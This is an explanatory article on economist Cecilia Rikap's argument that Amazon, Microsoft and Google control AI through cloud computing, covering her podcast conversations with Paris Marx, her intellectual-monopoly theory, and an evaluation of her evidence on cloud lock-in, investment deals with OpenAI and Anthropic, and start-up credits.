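# Cecilia Rikap on Tech Won't Save Us: how Amazon, Microsoft and Google control AI, and the public alternatives she proposes

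## Who is Cecilia Rikap, and what did she discuss on Tech Won't Save Us?

Cecilia Rikap is an economist at University College London (UCL) who studies how large companies gain power over knowledge, data and technology. Her recent work concerns Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest sellers of cloud services. Cloud services are computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet from a company's data centres. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need a great deal of these services, and Rikap argues that this gives the three firms control over much of AI, including companies they do not own. She has made this case in books, reports and several conversations with the Canadian technology writer Paris Marx on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us.

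Rikap is an associate professor at UCL's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose, where she was also head of research by the end of 2024. Before UCL, she lectured in international political economy at City, University of London, and was a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's research council. The idea in the subtitle of her book *Capitalism, Power and Innovation: Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism Uncovered* underlies nearly everything she has since written about AI. In an article for the website Social Europe, she was already urging the European Union to fund "a truly public cloud", though she granted that Europe would probably never catch up with the leaders. Her latest book is *The Rulers: Corporate Power in the Age of AI and the Cloud*. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) identifies those rulers as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

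### The conversations with Paris Marx

Marx started Tech Won't Save Us in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. Its website calls it a "left-wing tech podcast" inspired by the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The podcast's premise is that capitalism constrains how technology develops, because companies want to control workers and turn everything into something they can sell. Marx wants listeners to hear what most technology media leave out, and hopes that "knowledge will enable action". Listeners support the show through subscriptions, and Marx makes it in partnership with the American magazine The Nation.

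Rikap took part in Marx's *Data Vampires*, a four-part 2024 series about data centres. For the first episode, Marx interviewed Rikap and Dwayne Monroe, a cloud consultant. It covers the "hyperscale" (largest) data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are building around the world, the power these centres give the three firms over other companies, and the resources they take from the places where they are built. For the third episode, on the energy demands of generative AI, Marx interviewed Rikap and four others, including Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face. That episode also covers technology companies' efforts to rewrite the rules of climate accounting as their emissions rise.

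After the series ended, Marx released the longer interviews as bonus episodes for paying supporters. Rikap's came out in November 2024, with a free excerpt released as the *Patreon Preview* "How Cloud Giants Cement Their Power".

The central conversation has the same title, *How Cloud Giants Cement Their Power w/ Cecilia Rikap*. Tech Won't Save Us released it to all listeners on 2 January 2025 as episode 257, which runs 44 minutes. It may well be the bonus interview made public, though Marx does not say so in the notes. The episode is about how the three companies gain power as other companies come to depend on their cloud services, and how generative AI makes that dependence worse. Marx links it to a report by Rikap on corporate control in AI and a policy paper that she and Marx wrote with others.

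In their next conversation, on 21 August 2025, Marx and Rikap turned from companies that depend on big technology firms to countries that do. *Why Countries Must Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2025) covers how relying on American technology companies harms other states. Digital sovereignty here means a political community's ability to control the digital technologies it depends on. The notes from Tech Won't Save Us list some of the events they discussed. A Microsoft executive had told a French Senate committee that the company could not guarantee data sovereignty if the US government requested information stored on its European servers. The United States had sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court and Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian judge who had been pushing back against the big technology companies. In Britain, the Labour Party had forced out the chair of the competition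 regulator to promote its growth agenda.

The French testimony raises a different worry from the one in January. Businesses and governments that depend on Microsoft's cloud both have to fear what Microsoft may charge or demand, but governments also have to fear what Washington may require of Microsoft. Rikap's theory is mainly about the first risk, and the two need separate evidence.

The latest of the four conversations, The Nation's *How Cloud Giants Wield Their Power Against Us All* (2026), dates from 30 July. When Marx introduced Rikap, he said she wrote *The Rulers*. Its subject, the widest of the four, is how networks of corporate power influence global politics, the economy and the way society views the world. Later that year Marx re-released the 2024 series as *Data Vampires Redux* to promote his book *Hyperscale*, which he says grew out of the series. He also referred listeners back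 to the July conversation.

The notes that Marx publishes with these episodes consist of a paragraph on the subject, a line about the guest and some links. They show what Marx and Rikap talked about, but they don't quote her or show how she argued a point on air or how far Marx pressed her. Transcripts would show more. In the notes to the first *Data Vampires* episode, Tech Won't Save Us credits Brigitte Pawliw-Fry with transcripts, and the podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of the January 2025 episode. Rikap also explains her reasoning in her written work.

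Marx, the podcast's host, is also campaigning for the public alternatives Rikap proposes. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024, a month before the central episode, sets out a programme for building public alternatives to the big companies' technology. Its five lead authors are Rikap, Marx, the economist Cédric Durand of the University of Geneva, and the social scientists Edemilson Paraná and Paolo Gerbaudo. Marx is open about his involvement and links to the paper in the notes for the January 2025, August 2025 and July 2026 episodes. In October 2025 he used the podcast's 300th episode, *We Need to Cut Our Dependence on US Tech* (2025), to explain his own reasons for wanting digital sovereignty. Anyone looking for the best objections to Rikap will therefore need other sources.

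### Intellectual monopoly and control without ownership

Marx links to *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, the report Rikap wrote for the British think tank Common Wealth in 2024. It contains her most complete short statement of the theory, and she begins with company law.

Rikap's first example of the difference between owning a company and controlling it is Alphabet, Google's parent. One class of Alphabet shares carries one vote per share, another carries ten, and a third carries none. At the end of 2023, Google's founders held 86.5 per cent of the ten-vote shares. Those holdings made up about 6 per cent of all Alphabet's shares but carried 51.5 per cent of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

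Rikap is more interested in how one organisation controls another than in control inside a single company. The familiar form relies on ownership. A multinational is legally a group of separate companies, sometimes hundreds, which a headquarters directs because it owns their shares. Rikap argues that another form, which she calls control beyond ownership, has spread since the 1970s. In this form, a leading firm steers other organisations and profits from their work without owning them. It can do so because it holds something they cannot operate without, usually an intangible asset such as a brand, a patent, a body of data or a piece of software.

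Her plainest example is franchising, which is common in the hotel and restaurant trade. The franchisor owns the brand, the business methods, the patented machinery and the registered designs. It imposes all of these on the franchisee at prices it sets, then takes a share of the franchisee's gross revenue, so it gets paid even when the franchisee loses money. To use invented figures, suppose a hotel takes in £1 million in a year, spends £980,000 on staff, rent and supplies, and owes the franchisor 5 per cent of revenue. The franchisor collects £50,000 and the hotel's owner loses £30,000. The owner has put up the capital and carries the risk, but the franchisor, which has no stake in the hotel, decides how it must operate.

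Rikap finds the same arrangement in global value chains, the networks of suppliers in many countries, each making part of a product. The leading firm may own few of the factories, but it knows who can do what and how to put the pieces together, and the suppliers cannot easily do without that knowledge. She extends the point to digital platforms, whose owners take part of the income of the independent developers who sell apps through them and also shape what those developers make and charge.

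Rikap calls the payment that flows to the leading firm in these cases an intellectual rent. Economists use "rent" for income beyond what a seller would need to stay in business under competition. An intellectual rent is the extra profit a firm earns because others must pay for knowledge or data that it keeps exclusive. Some of this is normal and, in the textbook account, useful. A firm that invents something earns unusual profits until its rivals adopt the invention or come up with a better one, and then the profits shrink. Rikap is concerned with cases where rivals don't catch up and the profits persist. Patents and copyright can delay rivals, and so can secrecy, since they can't copy an algorithm or a dataset they never see.

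Rikap speaks of intellectual monopoly when the rent lasts and the knowledge behind it came from many people outside the firm. She uses the term for a company that grows to a significant degree by turning knowledge and data produced with or by others into its own exclusive assets. The others, who may be universities, start-ups, suppliers or users, do part of the work, but the results are "disproportionately captured by a few giants".

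The idea predates Rikap. The Italian economist Ugo Pagano wrote of "intellectual monopoly capitalism" in the 2010s, arguing that stronger intellectual property rights, especially after the 1994 world trade agreement on them, had turned knowledge that many could have used at once into global private monopolies. Durand, Rikap's later co-author, and William Milberg, an economist at the New School in New York, then applied the concept to global value chains. Rikap emphasizes where the knowledge comes from and how a leading firm can outsource research to universities and start-ups while keeping for itself the ability to combine the results.

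This differs from monopoly in the ordinary sense, which means a very large share of the sales in one market. By that standard, none of the three companies has a monopoly, even in the cloud. In the Common Wealth report, Rikap puts Amazon at about a third of the world market in 2023, Microsoft at 22 per cent and Google at 11 per cent. A competition authority might see three rivals, two of them growing their share. Rikap's claim could still be true, because it concerns the relation between each company and the organisations that depend on it, many of which operate in other markets. That relation could also escape merger control, which applies when one company buys another or a stake in it.

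The concept doesn't specify when a firm becomes a monopoly. Almost any successful firm turns some shared knowledge into private assets, and "to a significant degree" sets no threshold. A franchise fee is also not necessarily exploitation, since a hotel owner may sign the contract because the brand brings in more than it costs. The theory alone can't distinguish capture from a fair price. That would take evidence about whether the weaker party has anywhere else to go and whether the leader's extra profits last long after rivals should have caught up.

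### What a cloud company sells

The industry calls these services the "public cloud". Rikap considers this a misuse of the word "public", since the business is private and highly profitable. Here the word means only that any paying customer can use the services. The most basic product is infrastructure, meaning storage and processing power sold by the hour or by the unit. The companies also sell finished software, access to datasets, and platforms on which customers build their own programs. Customers avoid the cost of building a data centre and instead pay according to how much they use.

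Rikap sees two kinds of rent in that bill. The customer pays for the machines much as a tenant pays a landlord. For software, she argues, most of the price is intellectual rent, because the company can sell the same code again at almost no extra cost and keep charging for it as long as it stays secret. Customers pay to use the program but, unless it is open source, never see its code, so they do not learn how to make one themselves. This, she argues, is why the rent in this trade does not shrink over time, contrary to textbook theory.

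Rikap says AI needs data, code and compute, and that "there is no AI if one of these three parts is missing". The code defines the model and how it is trained, and the data are the examples it learns from. Compute is the processing power needed to train the model and, later, to produce an answer each time somebody uses it. A start-up may have excellent code and good data but lack the computing power to use them, and most of the computing power for rent belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

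## How does renting out computing power give three companies control over AI?

Rikap starts from the fact that renting computing power usually makes sense for the customer. A company that owns its servers must buy enough for its busiest day and pay for them all year, while a renter pays only for what it uses. Start-ups gain most. One that needs a thousand processors for six weeks to train a model, and fifty after that, could hardly justify buying the thousand, but it can rent them. In the Common Wealth report, Rikap grants that start-ups have spread around the world because renting makes them cheaper to launch. But she objects that they are "born as endless rent payers", with no prospect of ever doing without the companies they rent from.

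### Why customers find it hard to leave

A cloud company's software ties customers to it more strongly than its processing power does, since another company's processors can do much the same work. In the Green European Journal interview *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technologies. Her example is Netflix, whose app depends on thousands of smaller digital services. Many of these do routine jobs that other companies need too, so even Netflix does not write all the code itself. Companies used to pay a supplier more to tailor such software to them. Now they rent it ready-made, and it runs on the cloud company's machines.

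A customer that wants to leave has to replace each rented part, rewrite the code that connects to it and move its data. Rikap noted in Social Europe's *Enclosing the internet* that Netflix has said it could not easily switch from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The sellers create some of the obstacles themselves. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, wrote in the Financial Times' *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three* that competition authorities in Europe, the United States, Australia and Japan have documented technical barriers to switching, excessive charges for moving data and the bundling of cloud services with other products.

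Rikap also argues that hidden code keeps customers from learning, whereas companies that bought earlier kinds of information technology could adapt it and sometimes improve on it. Her example is Siemens, the German engineering group, which launched a cloud platform called MindSphere to store and analyse data from the equipment it sells. Only a year later, AWS took over part of the platform's development because Siemens needed computing services that it could not build itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had meanwhile entered Siemens' medical business, where they could become serious rivals. The example is better evidence of dependence than of a failure to learn. By Rikap's own account, Siemens led Europe in AI patents granted, so it was still inventing specialised products on top of the general services it rented.

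### What the cloud companies earn

A customer who comes for one cloud service ends up paying for others, because stored data is of little use until somebody processes it and a program needs a machine to run on. Rikap observes that processing power is the expensive part, especially for large amounts of data, while software and datasets are cheaper and sometimes free. Outside firms supply many of these cheaper products, but the cloud company owns the machines and keeps everything it earns from them.

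Those firms sell through the cloud company's marketplace, an online shop for software and data. By January 2023, AWS had 6,783 registered partners, including Barracuda Networks, a security company with 49 products on AWS, and 2,374 companies with only one. According to Rikap, Amazon limits how much these sellers may raise their prices in a year and takes one to three months to approve a change. This gives Amazon a direct form of control over companies it doesn't own. Rikap also argues that most of the single-product sellers depend completely on big technology companies for their revenue. Her count can't establish that, because a company with one product on AWS may also sell it elsewhere.

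Rikap also writes that Amazon charges a 30 per cent fee on each sale. That is wrong for 2024, the year she published the report. On 5 January 2024, AWS (2024) cut its fee to 3 per cent for publicly listed software subscriptions and datasets, and to between 1.5 and 3 per cent for privately negotiated deals. Its full published schedule has one much higher rate, 20 per cent for server products, which include machine-learning products.

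The earlier rates are less certain. In *What is AWS Marketplace store fee for paid products?*, a post on Amazon's question-and-answer forum, AWS re:Post, a user recalled a previous fee of 20 per cent and said that Microsoft and Google had already cut theirs to 3 per cent. A forum post is weak evidence, but if the user was right, Amazon lowered its fee after its competitors did. The mistake weakens Rikap's argument only a little, because she thinks renting out machines brings in more money than the marketplace. A low fee attracts more software, which attracts customers who rent processors.

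### What generative AI adds

Rikap's written work explains why she thinks generative AI deepens this dependence, a theme of the January 2025 episode of Tech Won't Save Us. One reason is the amount of computing it requires. Training a large model takes more advanced, interconnected processors than even OpenAI could assemble alone, so OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The computing bills also continue after training ends.

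Customers also depend on the providers' expertise, because few engineers know how to set up thousands of processors to train a model. Microsoft learned a good deal about this by serving OpenAI, then turned that knowledge into a standard service for other customers. Companies that don't want to train a model can rent a finished one. Either way, the provider does the difficult work and keeps the skill needed to do it.

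Rikap's remaining reason is that AI services improve as customers use them. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, gives better predictions the more data it has to learn from. She concludes that the more a cloud company rents out its models, the more data they process and the further ahead it gets. But a model learns while its developer trains it, and summarising a customer's contract later doesn't change it. The contract improves the model only if the provider keeps it and uses it in another round of training, which the customer's terms may or may not allow. Rikap explains how customers' use could improve the models, but she supports the claim with two general papers on AI and cites none of the providers' terms, so she hasn't shown that it does.

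Rikap has since made a related claim that is easier to defend. She told Noyon (2026), in *Les géants du numérique sont des prédateurs de la connaissance*, that most companies use cloud software to plan their supply chains, forecast demand, monitor workers or protect themselves from hackers. She said the cloud companies learn about these activities through metadata, such as records of who used which service, when and how much. Providers need some of these records to bill customers, so they have this advantage even if they don't train models on customers' files.

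### Why large companies accept dependence

Start-ups may have to rent computing power, but Disney and Walmart could afford their own data centres. Rikap's *The Rulers* examines why such companies rent anyway. According to a summary by the book's publisher, Verso, she draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture capital, acquisitions, open-source software, AI conferences and patents.

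Rikap argues that the big customers get something valuable in return. In the abstract of her Oxford Internet Institute talk, *Who rules the AI age*, she names eleven of them, including Disney, Walmart, McDonald's, Nestlé, Pfizer and Toyota. They use data and AI on the big tech companies' clouds for scientific research, branding, managing workers and planning everything from supplies to demand. She calls these relationships "highly unequal alliances". According to *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review of the book by the editor of the website Critical Takes, multinationals are willing, though not always happy, to be locked in because the newest tools help them extract more value from their own industries.

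This makes the theory more plausible, because it doesn't require customers to be fooled. A retailer can pay rent to Microsoft and still come out ahead if the software helps it press its suppliers for lower prices or get more work out of its staff. On Rikap's view, those suppliers and workers then bear part of the cost. But this doesn't settle whether the price is fair. Interviews are a good way to find out why managers accept a cloud contract and whether they feel they could refuse. They are less suited to measuring how much of the price is rent, which would take figures on prices, costs and how much customers would save by leaving.

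Reviewers have mostly praised the book. Christiaens, in *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, credits Rikap with filling a gap, because most recent books on the subject focus on how technology companies dominate workers, consumers or governments rather than other businesses. Alex Shephard of The New Republic found Rikap "troubling and persuasive" on the limits of anti-monopoly tactics. His comment appears in *The Rulers*, the page of the American distributor Penguin Random House, where reviews are selected to promote the book. Jacobin's review is admiring but describes as "bold" her claim that the three companies can control nearly every organisation and nation that relies on AI.

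### DeepSeek and the price of models

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. It cost over 90 per cent less to use than OpenAI's latest comparable model, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek’s R1 Launch Shows There Are No Moats Among Large Language Models*. Investors began to ask whether the American companies needed to spend so many billions on AI. That February, a Fortune commentary, *DeepSeek shows AI startups can now outpace the tech giants* (2025), predicted that smaller, specialised models would perform well without massive cloud infrastructure, giving start-ups more leverage.

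Rikap's theory implies the opposite. She explained why in 2024, using the example of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets people download. Meta has no public cloud, so Llama ran on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and users still had to rent processors even though the model was free. In the Noyon interview she discussed DeepSeek itself. The share price of Nvidia, which designs the most advanced AI chips, plunged when DeepSeek's model appeared because it needed less computing power. Rikap says Nvidia was vulnerable because its power is confined to one segment of the industry, and she considers OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop frontier models, exposed in the same way. She thinks the cloud companies are much stronger because they monopolize a space that everyone else needs.

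Their first response to R1 fits her account. Victor reported in *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all made the model available to customers within days. Unlike with other models, they did not at first charge for it by the amount of text it generated. They wanted to rent out more servers. Morningstar's analysts, who have no stake in Rikap's theory, came to a similar conclusion. They expected all three companies to gain from cheaper models in the long run because they treated models and cloud computing as complements, goods that people use together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other.

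That conclusion depends on how much demand grows. If a new model needs a tenth of the computing for each answer, and the price of computing stays the same, revenue from renting processors rises only if customers ask for more than ten times as many answers. Spending on cloud infrastructure has risen sharply since R1 came out. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites Synergy Research Group figures showing that it reached $143 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $43 billion more than a year earlier. Cheaper models didn't stop that growth, though they are only one possible cause of it.

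DeepSeek is stronger evidence that the cloud companies profit from AI than that they control it. They earned money from a model they had not developed and whose success they had not planned. Customers can also move the model to another cloud, which they can't do with a secret model. Open models therefore weaken the dependence that Rikap considers strongest, even though the cloud companies still collect rent from them.

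### Competition and the ways around the three companies

Rikap put the three companies' combined share of the world cloud market at 65 per cent for 2023, and Haranas reported 67 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The market grew to $168 billion in the third quarter. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Google's share had risen three percentage points in a year, while Amazon's had fallen three and Microsoft's had also fallen somewhat, so the three together probably held slightly less than a year before. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, so they do not show how much of the computing used for AI the three companies supply. They also leave out machines that companies own and run themselves.

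The three companies do compete. Google's cloud sales grew 103 per cent in a year, and AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. That is about 27 per cent of the market, down from roughly a third in 2023. Rikap reported in 2024 that Google was keeping its cloud prices low, partly at a loss, to win customers. This rivalry benefits companies choosing a cloud for the first time, and a retailer that would rather not pay Amazon can go to Microsoft or Google. Customers that have already built on one provider's software benefit less. According to the Critical Takes review, secrecy leaves the three free to collude quietly, but the review gives no example.

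Two newcomers, Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic is an awkward example of a challenger because it depends on the companies it competes with. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) points out that it relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power and for marketing its products, which Anthropic acknowledges in its stock market filing. Still, having three suppliers gives Anthropic more bargaining power than it would have with one.

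Nvidia is harder to fit into Rikap's argument, because it is the world's most valuable company and the cloud companies need its chips. In the Green European Journal interview, she distinguishes two kinds of power. A company has a chokepoint if it controls a market that others depend on, and a panopticon if it can observe what happens across a whole network. Nvidia has a chokepoint in chip design. She argues that only Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine several chokepoints with the widest view of the Western economy, and Nvidia's chips end up in their data centres anyway.

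But Nvidia and its partners are now investing to rent out Nvidia's chips through data centres that the three companies don't own. Rikap replies that this "shows how important the cloud is". It does, but she also argues that these three companies control the cloud, and a successful Nvidia cloud would weaken that claim. She also writes in the 2024 report that moving to a different technology giant would leave customers about as subordinate as before. That may be true, but it is an argument about large technology companies in general, not these three in particular.

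Customers can also spread their work over several clouds, or keep some of it on their own machines. In a note to the Common Wealth report, Rikap accepts that these arrangements give large companies more bargaining power, but says they cost enough to wipe out the savings that drew the companies to the cloud. Start-ups, she argues, can't afford them at all. The cost matters because even a customer that is able to leave its provider may find it too expensive to do so.

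A company that ran an open model entirely on its own machines would have no cloud bill. Rikap objects that start-ups lack the money for a data centre and the staff to maintain it. That is convincing for the largest models, but a small model built for one task may need only a few servers. Jacobin reports that most companies, and even states, that tried to bypass the three companies gave up because of the costs and the risk of falling behind technologically. That risk matters more for some uses than others. A hospital that uses AI to sort its letters can manage with last year's model, but a company that sells a coding assistant probably can't.

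## How can they control start-ups, researchers and open-source software that they do not own?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also invest in many of the start-ups that rent their machines. This is usually called corporate venture capital, in which an established company puts money into a start-up, generally for a minority stake. Like an ordinary venture capitalist, a cloud company may hope to sell its shares for more than it paid, but in the Common Wealth report Rikap lists other benefits it can get. It sees the technology early, can talk directly to the founders, has some say over their research, and makes them less likely to become rivals. The start-up also spends part of the investment on the cloud company's computing, so the cloud company gets money back as revenue and keeps its shares.

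How much of this an investor gets depends on the contract. Someone with 5 per cent of the shares and no special rights can do little except complain or sell. Most of these contracts are secret. The best source on them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator. They used the FTC's legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

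### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Rikap opens her report with November 2023, when OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone else who wanted to leave. Five days after the firing, Altman was back in charge. Rikap concludes that OpenAI had been "a Microsoft satellite" since 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion.

The episode is ambiguous evidence of Microsoft's control over OpenAI. If Microsoft had fully controlled the company, it would hardly have needed to offer Altman a job, but few minority investors could have made such an offer credibly. That month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared.

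Microsoft added $2 billion before ChatGPT came out and committed another $10 billion afterwards. Only a small part of the $10 billion went directly to OpenAI, and the rest was credit for computing on Azure, according to *Tech giants, not unicorns, lead the race to deliver on AI's promise* (Moore and Lang, 2025). Rikap thinks Microsoft did better this way than Google did by buying the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, because regulators gave the deal less attention and OpenAI could sell to companies such as Salesforce that would hesitate to buy from Microsoft, their competitor. She also writes that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to pause work on more advanced models and turn its existing model into an application, which became ChatGPT. If that is right, it is her clearest example of an investor steering research.

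Her statement that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI was too definite. A year later, FTC staff still knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership. They could cite only a reported cap of $92 billion on the profits Microsoft would receive, and a claim on profits is different from owning shares. OpenAI (2025) gave a firm figure when it reorganised its business in October 2025, putting Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 per cent, or 32.5 per cent before dilution from recent funding rounds.

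The rest of Rikap's account has gone out of date. Her proof of unequal power in 2024 was a contract that kept OpenAI from offering ChatGPT on other clouds. The companies have since renegotiated several times. The table below draws on their announcements, including Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026), and on *The real winners of the AI Race*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals. An API lets other companies' software use a model.

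| Terms | Where OpenAI can rent computing | Where it can sell its models | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original partnership | Azure only | Azure only | Privileged access |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declines the work | API on Azure only | Use in its own products, to 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, but OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | API on Azure only, most other products anywhere | Exclusive licence, to 2032 |
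| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Microsoft as main supplier | Anywhere, normally on Azure first | Non-exclusive licence, to 2032 |

The October 2025 announcement provides some of the best evidence for Rikap's argument, though it came too late for her report. It states that OpenAI "can now" develop some products with other companies and is "now able" to release certain models for anyone to download. The wording implies that Microsoft's consent had mattered for both. Microsoft had been restricted too, since it could "now" pursue human-level AI on its own. After OpenAI agreed a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft pointed out that many customer requests to OpenAI's models through Amazon would still run on Azure. Such terms decide what a company may make and where it may sell, which is what Rikap means by control without ownership. By April 2026, OpenAI had negotiated an end to most of them.

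### What Amazon and Google got from Anthropic

Rikap's report mentions only Google as a backer of Anthropic, but by the end of 2024 Amazon had invested about three times as much, $8 billion against Google's $2.55 billion. Anthropic had in turn promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested in it.

FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company invests $1 billion in a start-up, which spends $800 million of it on the investor's cloud. If serving the start-up costs $400 million, the investor has paid a net $600 million for a $1 billion stake. The investor gets this discount only if its machines would otherwise have been idle. If another customer would have paid $800 million to use them, the investor has given up that income, so the stake has cost the full $1 billion.

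Rikap argues that cloud credits cost the providers very little, which assumes that their machines would otherwise be mostly idle. Her reasoning holds for software, which a company can copy for almost nothing, and for small projects on a huge network, but not for scarce AI chips. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and one cloud company admitted internally in 2023 that it was turning away start-ups that needed processors for short periods.

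The internal documents show what else the cloud companies wanted. One lists a large cloud commitment first among the strategic reasons for a partnership. In another, a company noted that it risked little by building machines for its partner, because it could rent them to others or use them itself. A third describes a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". One cloud company could see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. FTC staff hid many of the names to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company did what.

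Some of this is a supplier learning from a customer. But in at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that the cloud companies had used such consultation rights to varying degrees.

The developers also gained discounted computing, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' customers. The FTC staff report covers only three partnerships and does not assess whether any of them harmed competition or broke the law. It mostly describes effects that the terms "could" or "might" have.

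Cloud companies can also get a start-up's people and technology without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of Inflection, an AI developer, to run its own AI division. Moore and Lang report that it also agreed a $650 million licensing deal with Inflection. Google made a similar arrangement with Character.ai, and Amazon with Adept.

### How far the investments reach

The deals with OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptional in size, so Rikap also looked at other AI start-ups. She used Crunchbase, a commercial database of investments, to find every AI company that had received funding between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and February 2024. She counted how often each investor appeared among a company's top five investors. Google came third, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, both of which specialise in very young companies. Microsoft came tenth. The only public body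 in the top ten was Innovate UK, Britain's innovation agency.

Rikap also mapped 150 of the most prominent investors, linking those that had often funded the same companies, and used software to sort them into clusters. Every cluster except those for healthcare included at least one large technology company. That category covered Samsung, SAP, Intel, Nvidia and Tencent as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She takes this to mean that these companies control most of the AI start-up world.

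The map can't support that, because a link shows that two investors backed the same start-ups, but not how much either paid or what rights they received. The link between Google and a venture fund would look the same whether Google held 2 per cent of a company and the fund held 30 per cent, or the reverse. Y Combinator funded more AI companies than Google did, but Rikap doesn't conclude that Y Combinator controls them. The study does establish that Google and Microsoft had many chances to gain influence, and that most of the companies they could have influenced were applying AI rather than building large models of their own.

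In her best-known figure, Rikap writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or $18 billion. Her Crunchbase ranking counts companies rather than dollars, so it can't confirm this, but the deals already described come close. Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI, Amazon's first $4 billion for Anthropic and Google's $2.55 billion for Anthropic add up to about $16.5 billion. If Rikap's figure includes those deals at their announced value, nearly all of the money went to two companies, much of it was computing credit, and some was a promise to pay later. The figure is a poor guide to the three firms' hold over the hundreds of other start-ups they fund.

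In a later paper, *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, Kim and Widder (2025) also used Crunchbase. They found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were each the only investor in 53 to 57 per cent of the deals they joined, compared with an average of 34 per cent for Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. This is better evidence of influence than Rikap's links, because a start-up with one investor has no other to turn to when they disagree. However, many of the deals are small. More than half of Google's and Microsoft's, and about a quarter of Amazon's, came through accelerators, which give very young companies some money, advice and cloud credits. Some of Google's accelerators require participants to use its cloud.

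SOMO found that in mid-2025, ten of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, and nine sold their models through the three companies' platforms. The European Parliament's contract, for example, tied it to Amazon, so it chose from the models on Amazon's cloud and picked Anthropic's Claude for its historical archives. Some companies found computing elsewhere, but not every company could do the same. Elon Musk's xAI built a huge data centre in Memphis, and the AI company Hugging Face trained one model, Bloom, on a French public supercomputer.

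### When the credits run out

Most start-ups will never negotiate a deal like OpenAI's. They are more likely to receive cloud credits, which they can spend with only one provider. According to Kim and Widder, Amazon offers AI start-ups up to $300,000 in credits, three times what it offers others. Rikap regards credits as venture capital that the recipient can use for only one purpose. They also let a provider see which projects are succeeding, so that it can buy or copy them.

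A start-up that received $300,000 in credits and used $25,000 of computing a month would pay nothing for a year. (All the figures in this example except the $300,000 are invented.) After that, it would have to find $300,000 a year in cash. If its customers brought in $15,000 a month, it would be $10,000 short each month before paying any wages. If more customers raised its computing use to $50,000 a month, the credits would last only six months.

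A rival cloud offers the same computing for $20,000 a month. Moving would save $5,000 a month, but rewriting the software and transferring the data would cost $90,000 in engineers' time, so the move would take 18 months to pay for itself. A start-up with eight months of cash left can't wait that long. It will probably stay, raise more money or use less computing.

The outcome changes if the rival also offers $150,000 in credits. The start-up could then spend $90,000 on moving and still be $60,000 better off. Credits tie a young company to a provider, but a rival's credits can cover the cost of switching, at least while the company is small enough to move and promising enough for a rival to want as a customer.

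### Researchers and open-source software

Amazon also gives credits to academics. In 2018, the last year for which Rikap found public figures, it made 387 such grants to 216 organisations, including 49 to the University of California and 32 to Harvard. She thinks the companies' influence on research goes beyond these grants. In a study of presentations at 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020, she found about 100 universities and public research organisations with scholars who also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. These scholars keep their students and academic standing while earning a company salary.

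They and their colleagues also do joint work with the companies. Rikap and the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that large technology companies had written thousands of papers with outside organisations but shared only about a dozen patents with them. Of her evidence on research, this best fits her theory of intellectual monopoly, because many people contribute and one party ends up with the exclusive rights. A fair test would also need to show how many of the companies' patents came from the joint work, because a firm has no reason to share a patent on something it invented alone.

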